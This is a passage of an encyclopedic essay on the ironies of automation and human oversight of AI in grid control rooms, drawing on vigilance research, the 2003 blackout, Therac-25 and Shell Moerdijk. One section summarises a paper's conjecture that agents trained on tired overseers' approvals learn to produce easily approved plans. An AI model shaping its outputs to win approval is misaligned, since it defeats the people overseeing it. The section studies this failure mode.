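# The ironies of automation and human oversight of AI in grid control rooms

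## Bainbridge's argument about what automation leaves to the operator

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when engineers automate an industrial process but keep a person to supervise it. The name comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Her central point is that automation takes away the easy parts of the job of an operator, the person in a control room who monitors a plant or power grid and can act on it, and can thereby make the difficult parts harder. The argument now also bears on whether a person supervising an AI system that runs a grid really oversees it. Oversight is meaningful when the person has the time, information, skill and authority to catch and correct errors, and nominal when it exists on paper but would rarely catch or correct one.

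### What people do in a grid control room

Generators on a power grid have to match customers' demand from moment to moment. When they produce too little, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value (60 cycles per second in North America), and when they produce too much, it rises. Large swings can damage turbines. Operators also keep voltages within a safe range and keep the flow on each line below the level at which the wire overheats and sags. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the rule governing these duties, the "N-1 criterion", which requires operators to run the system so that it would survive the sudden loss of its most important single line or generator. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could survive the next one.

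Much of grid control is already automatic. Protective relays measure current and voltage and open a line's circuit breakers when the readings look like a short circuit. They act without human approval because instability can develop within a few sixtieths of a second. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power plants to follow demand. If the frequency drops far enough, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. Operators still make the slower decisions: which plants should generate more, whether an odd reading means a bad sensor or a lost line, when to phone a neighbouring utility, when to declare an emergency, and when to black out some customers to prevent a wider collapse.

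Automation with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while automation with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, liken the approving person to a gate and the watching person to a switch. The test is whether the action goes ahead if the person does nothing, as it does with a human on the loop. A compulsory sign-off therefore counts as "in the loop" however routine it has become.

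By this test, operators are on the loop for automatic generation control. No one can step in before a relay acts, but engineers choose its settings beforehand, and Baum and Laux also count setting limits in advance as a form of control. Their terms describe only a person's position. They warn that this position is worth little unless the person also has the capacity, information and authority to use it, and Bainbridge's paper is largely about how automation can leave a person in a good position to intervene without the capacity or information to do so.

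### The leftover jobs

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, but her opening quotation names electric power networks as highly automated systems that still need people. Her argument starts with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the role. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, though she concedes that figures are scarce because the people who collect them are reluctant to publish. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also still leaves the operator every task that the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit a person, and the operator may get little support in doing them.

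They come down to two jobs: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill. Studies of process operators had shown that experienced operators move a plant to a new setting with few actions and a smooth change in output, while a novice's output swings back and forth around the target. This skill, especially the sense of how much to correct and when, fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be a novice again when it fails. They have to wait to see what each correction does, and cannot easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the plant or from their last correction. Because something is already wrong with the plant by then, the operator needs to be more skilled and less burdened than usual.

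Knowledge of the process also depends on practice. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They forget most of what they are taught in a classroom unless they put it into practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

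An operator also needs a picture of what the plant is doing now, which later safety engineers would call a process model. Bainbridge says this picture consists more of predictions and decisions that will be useful in the next few minutes or hours than of raw readings, and that it takes time to build. She reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who has to take over suddenly does not have that time and must act on minimal information.

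Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments had convinced Bainbridge that nobody can keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators will miss rare faults, so designers have to add automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working. Operators will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. The traditional fix, making them write readings in a log, does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

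### Can anyone check a computer that decides better?

Bainbridge finally argues that the human monitor has "an impossible task". The computer is there because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it is doing the job properly. If engineers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person can, with more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at what Bainbridge calls "some meta-level", whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. But if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either.

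Bainbridge's argument is convincing against having an operator redo each decision as the computer makes it, but it does not apply to checks that can be made without redoing the decision. A dispatcher who could never calculate the right output for hundreds of generators every few seconds can still see that the frequency has strayed from 60 hertz or that a line is above its rating. The step about acceptability applies only where human judgement is inadequate to the matter in hand. Companies also automate to save labour, and in those cases an experienced operator may recognise a bad decision. Nor does the argument apply to reviewing a day's decisions afterwards or fixing in advance what the computer may do, because neither happens in real time. Baum and Laux describe this advance control as asking whether the space of permitted decisions is tight enough, whereas a reviewer asks whether a particular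 decision was acceptable.

So the argument shows that an operator cannot check a computer's every decision in real time when the computer outperforms the operator. Bainbridge seems to have meant no more than that, since one of her own remedies is a computer whose decisions the operator can follow.

However, the remaining checks are weaker on a grid than they seem. A switching action can keep every reading within limits and still leave the system one failure away from collapse. To detect this, operators need contingency analysis software, which simulates the loss of particular lines and generators, so they end up relying on a second computer. Reviewing the action the next morning improves later decisions but is too late to stop a cascade that took minutes.

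### Her remedies and what they cost

Bainbridge's recommendations depend on how quickly a failure unfolds. A plant that is cheap and simple to shut down should shut down automatically. A grid is more like an aircraft in flight, her example of a system that must be stabilised while it runs. If a failure develops within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and act manually. For failures in between, they can gain time with well-rehearsed responses, which require frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

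Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills. Where that suggestion is "laughable", they should practise on simulators. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and she finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to supply intelligence.

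Bainbridge thinks the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in such training. Operators get practice in their ordinary work when alarms go off all day, but they get none when the automation almost never needs help, and the rare failures are no easier to handle.

Bainbridge also argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault hides it until it can no longer compensate. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, describes an example in a 2017 review also titled *Ironies of Automation*. A Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the crew recovered only just in time.

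Finally, if operators must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly proposes reducing the speed or scope of today's autonomous systems' decisions to what human supervisors can handle. The owner then gives up some of the performance that justified the automation. Bainbridge also cites a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

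### FirstEnergy's silent alarms, 14 August 2003

Her question about who notices a failed alarm system arose in practice in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after 14:14 that afternoon, the program that alerted operators to significant changes on the grid stalled, and FirstEnergy had nothing to signal such a failure. The rest of the computer system kept collecting valid data, so an operator could have found the true state of the grid by checking the displays one by one. Operators had no reason to do so, because an absence of alarms normally meant that the grid was fine.

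At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. The stalled program moved intact to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's computer staff, who were not running the grid. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarms had not come back, and the staff did not ask the operators about them.

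Meanwhile, three 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and shut off at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, although each was loaded within its emergency rating. People outside the control room noticed the trouble first. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. Calls followed from a nuclear plant and the regional reliability coordinator. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating.

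From then on the operators had to take over without knowing the current state of the grid. At 15:56 FirstEnergy still believed the trouble was in someone else's system. The Task Force concluded from its modelling that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, when a fourth major line tripped, could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy did not attempt this. Its operators had learned on the job and had no simulator training for emergencies. The blackout hit an area with an estimated 50 million people.

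The case supports her point about alarms much better than her point about lost skill. The program that failed handled alarms. It had not been running the grid in the operators' place, so nothing suggests that automation had weakened their skills. The Task Force also blamed uncut trees, poor understanding of the system's voltage problems and weak support from the regional coordinators.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry's standards body, calls the operators "complicit" because by its count they went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm before they suspected anything. Bainbridge's argument puts more of the responsibility on the designer, who can know in advance that people are bad at noticing when a system that usually works goes silent.

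Bainbridge had named the engineering answer in 1983, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but it became a general requirement for US grid operators much later. *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016), from the federal energy regulator FERC, approved rules that require control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy's restart suggests that such a monitor has to test whether the processor is producing alarms, because a check there found the program running while it produced none.

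### Reception

Strauch found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by early November 2016, compared with 564 for a 1980 article on cockpit automation by Wiener and Curry that had raised several of the same concerns. He also matches later accidents to her predictions. On one cruise ship, the automatic navigation system was making unexpectedly sharp turns, and the second mate took manual control and made them worse, until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had described such oscillation after a takeover, although the mate's main difficulty seems to have been not knowing the settings that two senior officers had entered, rather than rusty steering. Matches picked out after the event show that her mechanisms can contribute to accidents, but not how often they do.

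Researchers have cited Bainbridge more readily than companies have adopted her remedies. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Strauch attributes the training shortfall mainly to cost, since training brings in no revenue. He expects the ironies to persist for as long as nobody can build a system free of anomalies and the public wants a human in reserve.

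Writers on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have adopted Bainbridge's argument with little change. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) starts from it to study how closely people scrutinise agents over repeated use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that overseeing agents degrades the abilities oversight requires.

Yet accidents became rarer as automation spread. Strauch reports falling rates in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power. The United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, but as of 2017 its most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. Strauch credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, and some of that equipment, such as cockpit terrain warnings, is automation. This record is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that the remaining failures fall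 to an operator whom automation has left less prepared to handle them. She did not argue that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall.

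## Complacency and skill loss in people who supervise automation

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on attention from experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in Britain during the Second World War. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. Mackworth sat people in front of a blank dial whose pointer moved in regular steps, and asked them to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They watched for two hours, and missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour. Other researchers have since found a similar decline in process control and semi-automated train operation. The size of the decline in a working control room is less certain, because experienced operators know what to look for and have more to look at than one pointer.

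Unlike the pointer in Mackworth's experiment, automation does some of the watcher's work. Because it is usually right, the person supervising it may come to rely on it.

### Complacency and automation bias

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first experimental evidence that reliance on automation affects performance. Volunteers handled several tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to notice when the routine missed a fault. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the other group. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

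Boredom can't be the whole explanation, then. People with several tasks seem to give less attention to the automated one, which is reasonable until the machine fails. Relieving an operator of other duties should reduce complacency, but an operator who only watches a quiet screen faces the same monotony as the people in Mackworth's experiment.

Experimenters also have to make the automation fail several times in a session to get enough data. People are often poor at catching the first failure and improve afterwards, so laboratory results may understate how poorly an operator would monitor software that fails once a year.

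Automation complacency is checking automation too little because it has usually been right, as when a dispatcher never opens the line-flow display because the AI has reported no problem. Automation bias is following a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, as when a dispatcher sees an overload on the display and still approves the AI's switching plan that would make it worse. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both to overlapping failures of attention and found them in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The difference matters to designers because a better display may help an operator who lacks information but not one who has it and discounts it.

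### The lumberjack prediction

"Degree of automation" is researchers' term for how much of a task a machine does. A common scale has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a grid, contingency analysis software works at the second stage, a program that recommends which line to switch works at the third, and automatic generation control extends to the fourth. The degree rises when a machine takes on a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

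The "lumberjack" prediction is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails, much as a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues attribute the extra harm to a loss of situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what the system is doing now and will do next. They base the prediction on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of them co-wrote.

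The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, from 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down and people had to do the task by hand, from nine. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29.

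The losses seemed to be steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of them measured it. If the pattern holds, it matters a good deal to grid owners, because the same boundary separates software that warns of dangerous line losses from software that recommends what to do about them. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a person's decision without intending to. The person still makes the final choice, but the aid has replaced their analysis, and they risk becoming a passive supervisor.

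Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that all but four of the 18 experiments had used students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and another gave them a futuristic task that only partly overlapped with it. That leaves one experiment with airline pilots and one with air traffic controllers. The pilots did routine work better with more automation, while the controllers' results showed no relationship with the degree of automation on any measure.

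The controllers' experiment was also the only one of the four that tested performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis therefore contained no case of professionals doing worse at their own job because a more automated system had failed. But it scored every difference that wasn't statistically significant as no difference, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in a small group of professionals.

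### Eight crews in a nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. Eight crews of three each used a computer system that helped them carry out operating procedures at four settings, from manual to highly automated. At each setting, a different pressure relief valve stuck open while the crew was testing the valves, and the crew had to close a second valve to block it. The same fault caused trouble again when a disturbance, and later an automatic reactor shutdown, activated the relief system.

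The degree of automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they dealt with the fault. Contrary to the lumberjack prediction, their situation awareness rose with more automation. The degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in their situation awareness scores.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their first objection was that the automation had kept working when the valve failed. A working system that helps people manage faults might well help them more at a higher setting. They wanted to see what crews would do if the procedure system disappeared or recommended a wrong step.

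That complaint is only partly right. The procedure system could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crews lost its help at that point, but it never gave them bad advice. The result is relevant to a grid operator whose software can't suggest a next step after a line trips, but not to one whose software confidently recommends the wrong switching action.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) uses three aviation events to argue against defining failure too narrowly. Automation can work as designed and still do harm because a sensor has given it false data. To the operator, this is a failure like any other, and a grid AI that acted on readings from a faulty meter would fail in the same way. Experimenters have rarely studied such cases.

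The other objections concerned what the experiment measured. It did not measure routine performance, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, so it cannot show that there is no trade-off. It shows only that the expected loss did not appear.

The researchers also tested awareness after each scenario, by asking operators to rate how important various plant readings had been and comparing their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that the meta-analysis had also used indirect signs of awareness, such as errors. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not make the ratings a better measure of what the crews knew at the time. The finding that automation improved awareness is probably the weakest part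 of the study.

The rejoinder is stronger on sample size. Wickens and colleagues had suggested that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. *The Harder They Fall?* adds data from two more scenarios from the same series of experiments and again reports no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). The larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. A large loss of performance in this setting therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

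Operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" as the automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought the original paper had played this down. The ratings may reflect unfamiliarity with the software, or dislike of it, as much as actually being out of the loop. But crews can feel out of the loop before their results get worse, particularly when the fault has a known fix.

The evidence supports the prediction fairly well for students doing simplified tasks, but the question is unsettled for licensed crews. To settle it, an experiment would need to let experienced operators use a system on ordinary shifts long enough to trust it, then have the system give them a plausible but wrong recommendation.

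### Rail signallers

Rail signalling resembles running a grid more than most laboratory tasks do. A signaller controls a network in real time, keeps trains safely apart, and reroutes them when part of the network closes. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, on a simulator of the area they normally controlled. The signallers either set every route by hand, used fixed routes that they could cancel, or left the routing to a program that followed the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Each run lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through a researcher announced that a busy station platform had closed.

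| Level of automation | Mean score against the timetable (standard deviation) | Workload before and after the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | Time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 75% (4.0) | 4.4, then 5.5 | 22 seconds |
| Fixed routes | 82% (5.0) | 3.3, then 4.4 | 236 seconds |
| Automatic route setting | 85% (1.9) | 1.8, then 3.7 | 365 seconds |

The highest level of automation gave the best average score and the least variation between signallers. But most of the gain came from the step between the lowest and middle levels, and the difference between the two automated levels was not statistically significant. Balfe and colleagues suggest that a middle level may offer much of the benefit at lower cost. When the platform closed, workload rose most sharply under the highest level, apparently because the signallers suddenly had to get involved in the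 routing, but it still stayed lower than under the other two levels.

These results support the routine half of the lumberjack prediction with real experts and a system they used at work. They provide much less evidence about failure. The program could not be relied on to make good decisions during disruption, but it did not break down, and someone told the signallers about the closure. The simulator also gave one score for the whole half-hour, which does not show whether the advantage of automation shrank after the closure. The researchers did not measure situation awareness, because signalling had no validated test for it. Time spent sitting back may indicate lower awareness, but people can sit back and still pay attention.

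Automation does not always reduce mental workload. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partly automated and manual driving. A driver in a partly automated car still has to watch the road, which may offset any effort the automation saves.

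### Which skills fade

All these experiments lasted hours at most, but Bainbridge worried about skills fading over years. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested for this loss in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised them. They had much more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew the aircraft seemed to keep more of these thinking skills.

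This finding partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected operators to lose their feel for manual control. It is not reassuring for grids, though, because a dispatcher's work consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that the pilots found hard. The study tested the pilots only once, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much skill each pilot had lost, or how fast.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations.

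If AI caused the fall, skill can fade within months, even in experts who keep doing the rest of the job themselves. But the researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the difference. Doctors also practice spotting growths on video images many times a day. Grid operators rarely use their emergency skills even without AI, so those skills could already be weak before any AI arrives. The two studies indicate that long experience does not reliably protect against skill loss, but they do not show how quickly a dispatcher would lose the ability to restore a grid.

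### Does overseeing AI agents wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that oversight "degrades the overseer". They ran no experiment, and some of the findings they cite support this claim better than others.

Some of these findings show people checking poorly, which they might have done on their first day. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Other users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Another study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they were using AI to do a task, not supervising it. The paper also draws on programmers' own accounts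 of how dull it is to approve an agent's actions all day. The colonoscopy result makes the thesis plausible, but testing it would require a study that measures the same overseers' ability to catch errors before and after months of overseeing, and the paper does not present one.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its overseers' approvals, and tired overseers approve any plan that reads smoothly, the agent will learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. This remains a conjecture, and it would apply to a control room only if the supplier trained its system on the operators' decisions.

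They question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something to read, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that is already running. This difference shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that is already failing, and explanations can make people trust a system more than they should.

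Many of their remedies change the approval step. The overseer could write down a decision before seeing the agent's, or choose among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. Developers could also save the overseer's attention for decisions that need judgement by letting the agent take some actions without asking and having software check whatever it can verify. Employers would provide breaks and rotation, have staff regularly do the work without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested, and drop output targets that penalise careful review. They would also not assign approvals to anyone who benefits from approving.

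The paper also proposes measuring oversight directly. It is a warning sign if review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, or if an overseer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that these measures are workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy them without reviewing any better. Early evidence suggests that users dislike designs that make them rely on AI less.

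Planting errors for operators to catch would give the clearest evidence of whether their oversight is meaningful or nominal, because a missed error shows that the check failed. But it would be unsafe to let a planted switching error reach live grid equipment. Employers would need a reliable way to block the error after an operator approved it, or would have to run the test on a simulator, where operators already expect something to go wrong.

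## Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts with the system around the person in the control room and what it allows them to know and do, rather than with personal weaknesses such as complacency and lost skill. Her accident model is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Most older models explain an accident as a chain of events in which one failure leads to the next. Leveson (2004) accepts that these models work well for losses caused by broken physical parts. They work less well when software does exactly what its developers intended and the result is dangerous, or when a person does the wrong thing because they are mistaken about the state of the plant.

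### The control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or program) sends control actions to a controlled process and gets feedback about it. On a grid, a dispatcher (the controller) tells a power plant to raise its output (the control action). This changes the power flows on the lines (the controlled process), and meters report the new flows (the feedback). The dispatcher chooses the next action using a process model, their belief about the state of the grid. A person's process model is also called a mental model, and a program's may be a set of stored variables.

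A process model can be wrong from the start because of poor training or a software flaw. It can also become wrong when feedback is incorrect, missing or late, as happened to FirstEnergy's operators when their alarm program stalled. A controller with a wrong process model can follow every rule and still do something dangerous.

Control loops also extend above the control room. Managers control operators through training, staffing and instructions, and regulators control companies through rules and inspections. Safety means keeping the system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce these constraints, whereas engineers traditionally define it by the probability and severity of failures.

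### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands were restarting a unit after maintenance. Workers had replaced its catalyst, pellets that speed up a reaction, and the operators had to soak the new pellets in ethylbenzene and warm the unit's two reactors. Less than two hours after heating began, one reactor exploded, and a connected vessel exploded 20 seconds later. The blast hit two workers and threw debris up to 800 metres.

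Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* (2017) reconstructed the accident from the Dutch Safety Board's report, using CAST, her method for investigating accidents with STAMP. Too little nitrogen and an unsteady flow of ethylbenzene had left some of the catalyst pellets dry. In the dry zones, ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, and there was not enough liquid to carry the heat away. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect these hot spots. The reactions accelerated and gave off gas.

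Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high. Liquid would have been dangerous in the flare, where the plant burns off excess gas, so a protective device closed the outlet to it, which also trapped the gas. Pressure rose from 7 bar to at least 93 in about two minutes, too fast for the relief valves to release it.

Leveson concludes that no physical control failed until the vessels burst. The outlet device kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but nobody had dealt with the conflict between keeping liquid in and letting gas out.

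The outlet had closed and reopened earlier that evening, but the second time it stayed closed, and the Safety Board could not explain why the control system had not reset it. In 2017 Leveson said the software needed close examination, but in her 2026 paper she treats the missing reset as a design decision. If it was a software bug, not quite everything worked as designed, although that would not change her point about the sensors and relief valves.

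### Why the operators added heat

In hindsight, the operators made serious mistakes. They began heating after only 45 minutes of steady circulation, added heat when they should not have, left the gas outlet closed and did not stop the process when it went outside its limits. Leveson says many accident reports end with a list like this. She regards human error as "a symptom of a system that needs to be redesigned" and tries to find out why each action made sense to the person at the time.

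Shell had set up the automatic control system for normal production. During startup most controls were on manual, supposedly to give the panel operator flexibility, so the operator had to balance several interlinked flows by hand. This was a particularly hard example of the leftover jobs Bainbridge described. The screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, which was difficult to judge from the fluctuating graphs. At about 21:30 the operator thought the reactors were warming too slowly and added heat. The design data specified 30°C an hour, but the work instructions omitted this, and the operator, the team leader and an engineer had agreed on 50°C an hour.

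The alarms did not help much. They had sounded regularly throughout the shift, and the operators took them as normal because earlier restarts had also been unstable. The operator and team leader had run the unit in production, but neither had restarted it after a catalyst change, which happens only once every three or four years. The alarm for high reactor temperature sounded 23 seconds before the explosion. By then, according to the Safety Board, opening the emergency pressure relief would probably have made no difference.

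Shell trained its operators to stabilise, slow down and stop a process that went outside its limits. But the instructions for this startup omitted some critical limits and misstated others, and company policy allowed operators to continue during a startup if they judged it safe. Management relied on them to notice something strange without giving them the information or training to recognise it. Their oversight was largely nominal, even though they had the authority to stop the unit and a manual trip switch to do so.

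Their false belief that the startup was safe came from higher up. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported this, but the catalyst had changed since. When Shell assessed the new catalyst pellets in 2014, it assumed they had the same properties as the old ones and ran no laboratory tests. A similar Shell plant at Nanhai in China had already had a runaway reaction far hotter than the designers' estimates, but nobody had reconsidered the danger. Dutch inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents.

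The operators had been taught to stop and did not, so this account could be criticised for excusing them too easily. But replacing them would have left the next crew with the same screens, instructions and false belief. The analysis of management is less complete, because Leveson had to make assumptions about parts of Shell's organisation and the official report did not explain why the control system gave no help during startup or why the unit had no emergency stop button.

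### Therac-25 and the "proceed" key

Requiring a person's approval does not help if the machine gives that person false information. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, was involved in six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron, and started the treatment when the screen showed that the beam was ready. Because she made the correction so quickly, one part of the software registered it but another did not, which left the machine with incompatible settings.

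The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the hospital's manuals did not explain. It classed the problem as low priority and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause. The patient had already received a massive overdose, and pressing the key gave him another. The operator could not see or hear him in the shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against the 180 prescribed.

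The operator was a human in the loop, since the machine would not resume until she pressed a key, but all the feedback she had indicated that the dose was too low. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same investigation, quotes testimony from an operator involved in one of the overdoses, without saying which. The operator had become insensitive to malfunctions because they were so common, and had understood from training that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 underdose messages on some days. At Tyler, even an operator who showed none of this apparent complacency and examined the screen carefully would have seen an underdose.

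Three weeks later the same fault occurred while she was treating another patient. This time the intercom worked, so she heard a loud noise and went into the room without pressing "P". The better feedback prevented a second dose, but the first killed him.

The software for an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same bug, but that machine also had independent hardware circuits that prevented the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner report that the bug only blew fuses on the Therac-20. The Therac-25 is in one respect a poor example of Leveson's general argument, because its software contained coding errors. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to specify how the software should handle a particular situation.

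### From explaining accidents to predicting them

Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to apply STAMP before anything has gone wrong. It has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback they get.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions that could lead to a hazard.
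4. Work out scenarios that could cause them, such as an operator adding heat because no display shows how fast the temperature is rising.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The first three examples below come from Moerdijk, and the fourth is hypothetical.

- **The controller takes an action that creates a hazard:** the operator adds heat to a reactor that is already developing hot spots.
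- **The controller fails to take a necessary action:** nobody reopens the gas outlet while gas is building up.
- **The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order:** heating starts before the liquid has soaked the pellets.
- **A continuous action lasts too long or stops too soon:** an operator keeps a steam valve open after the reactor has reached its target temperature.

In STAMP, every accident has the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent it. This is true almost by definition, so no accident could count against the model. A more useful test is whether people who use STPA find dangerous flaws that other analysts miss.

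### The fertiliser-plant comparison

Chemical companies commonly use an older method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A team goes through a plant's design and considers how each part might deviate from its intended operation, such as a pipe having no flow, and what would happen as a result. In 2022 Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas compared the two methods on a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant.

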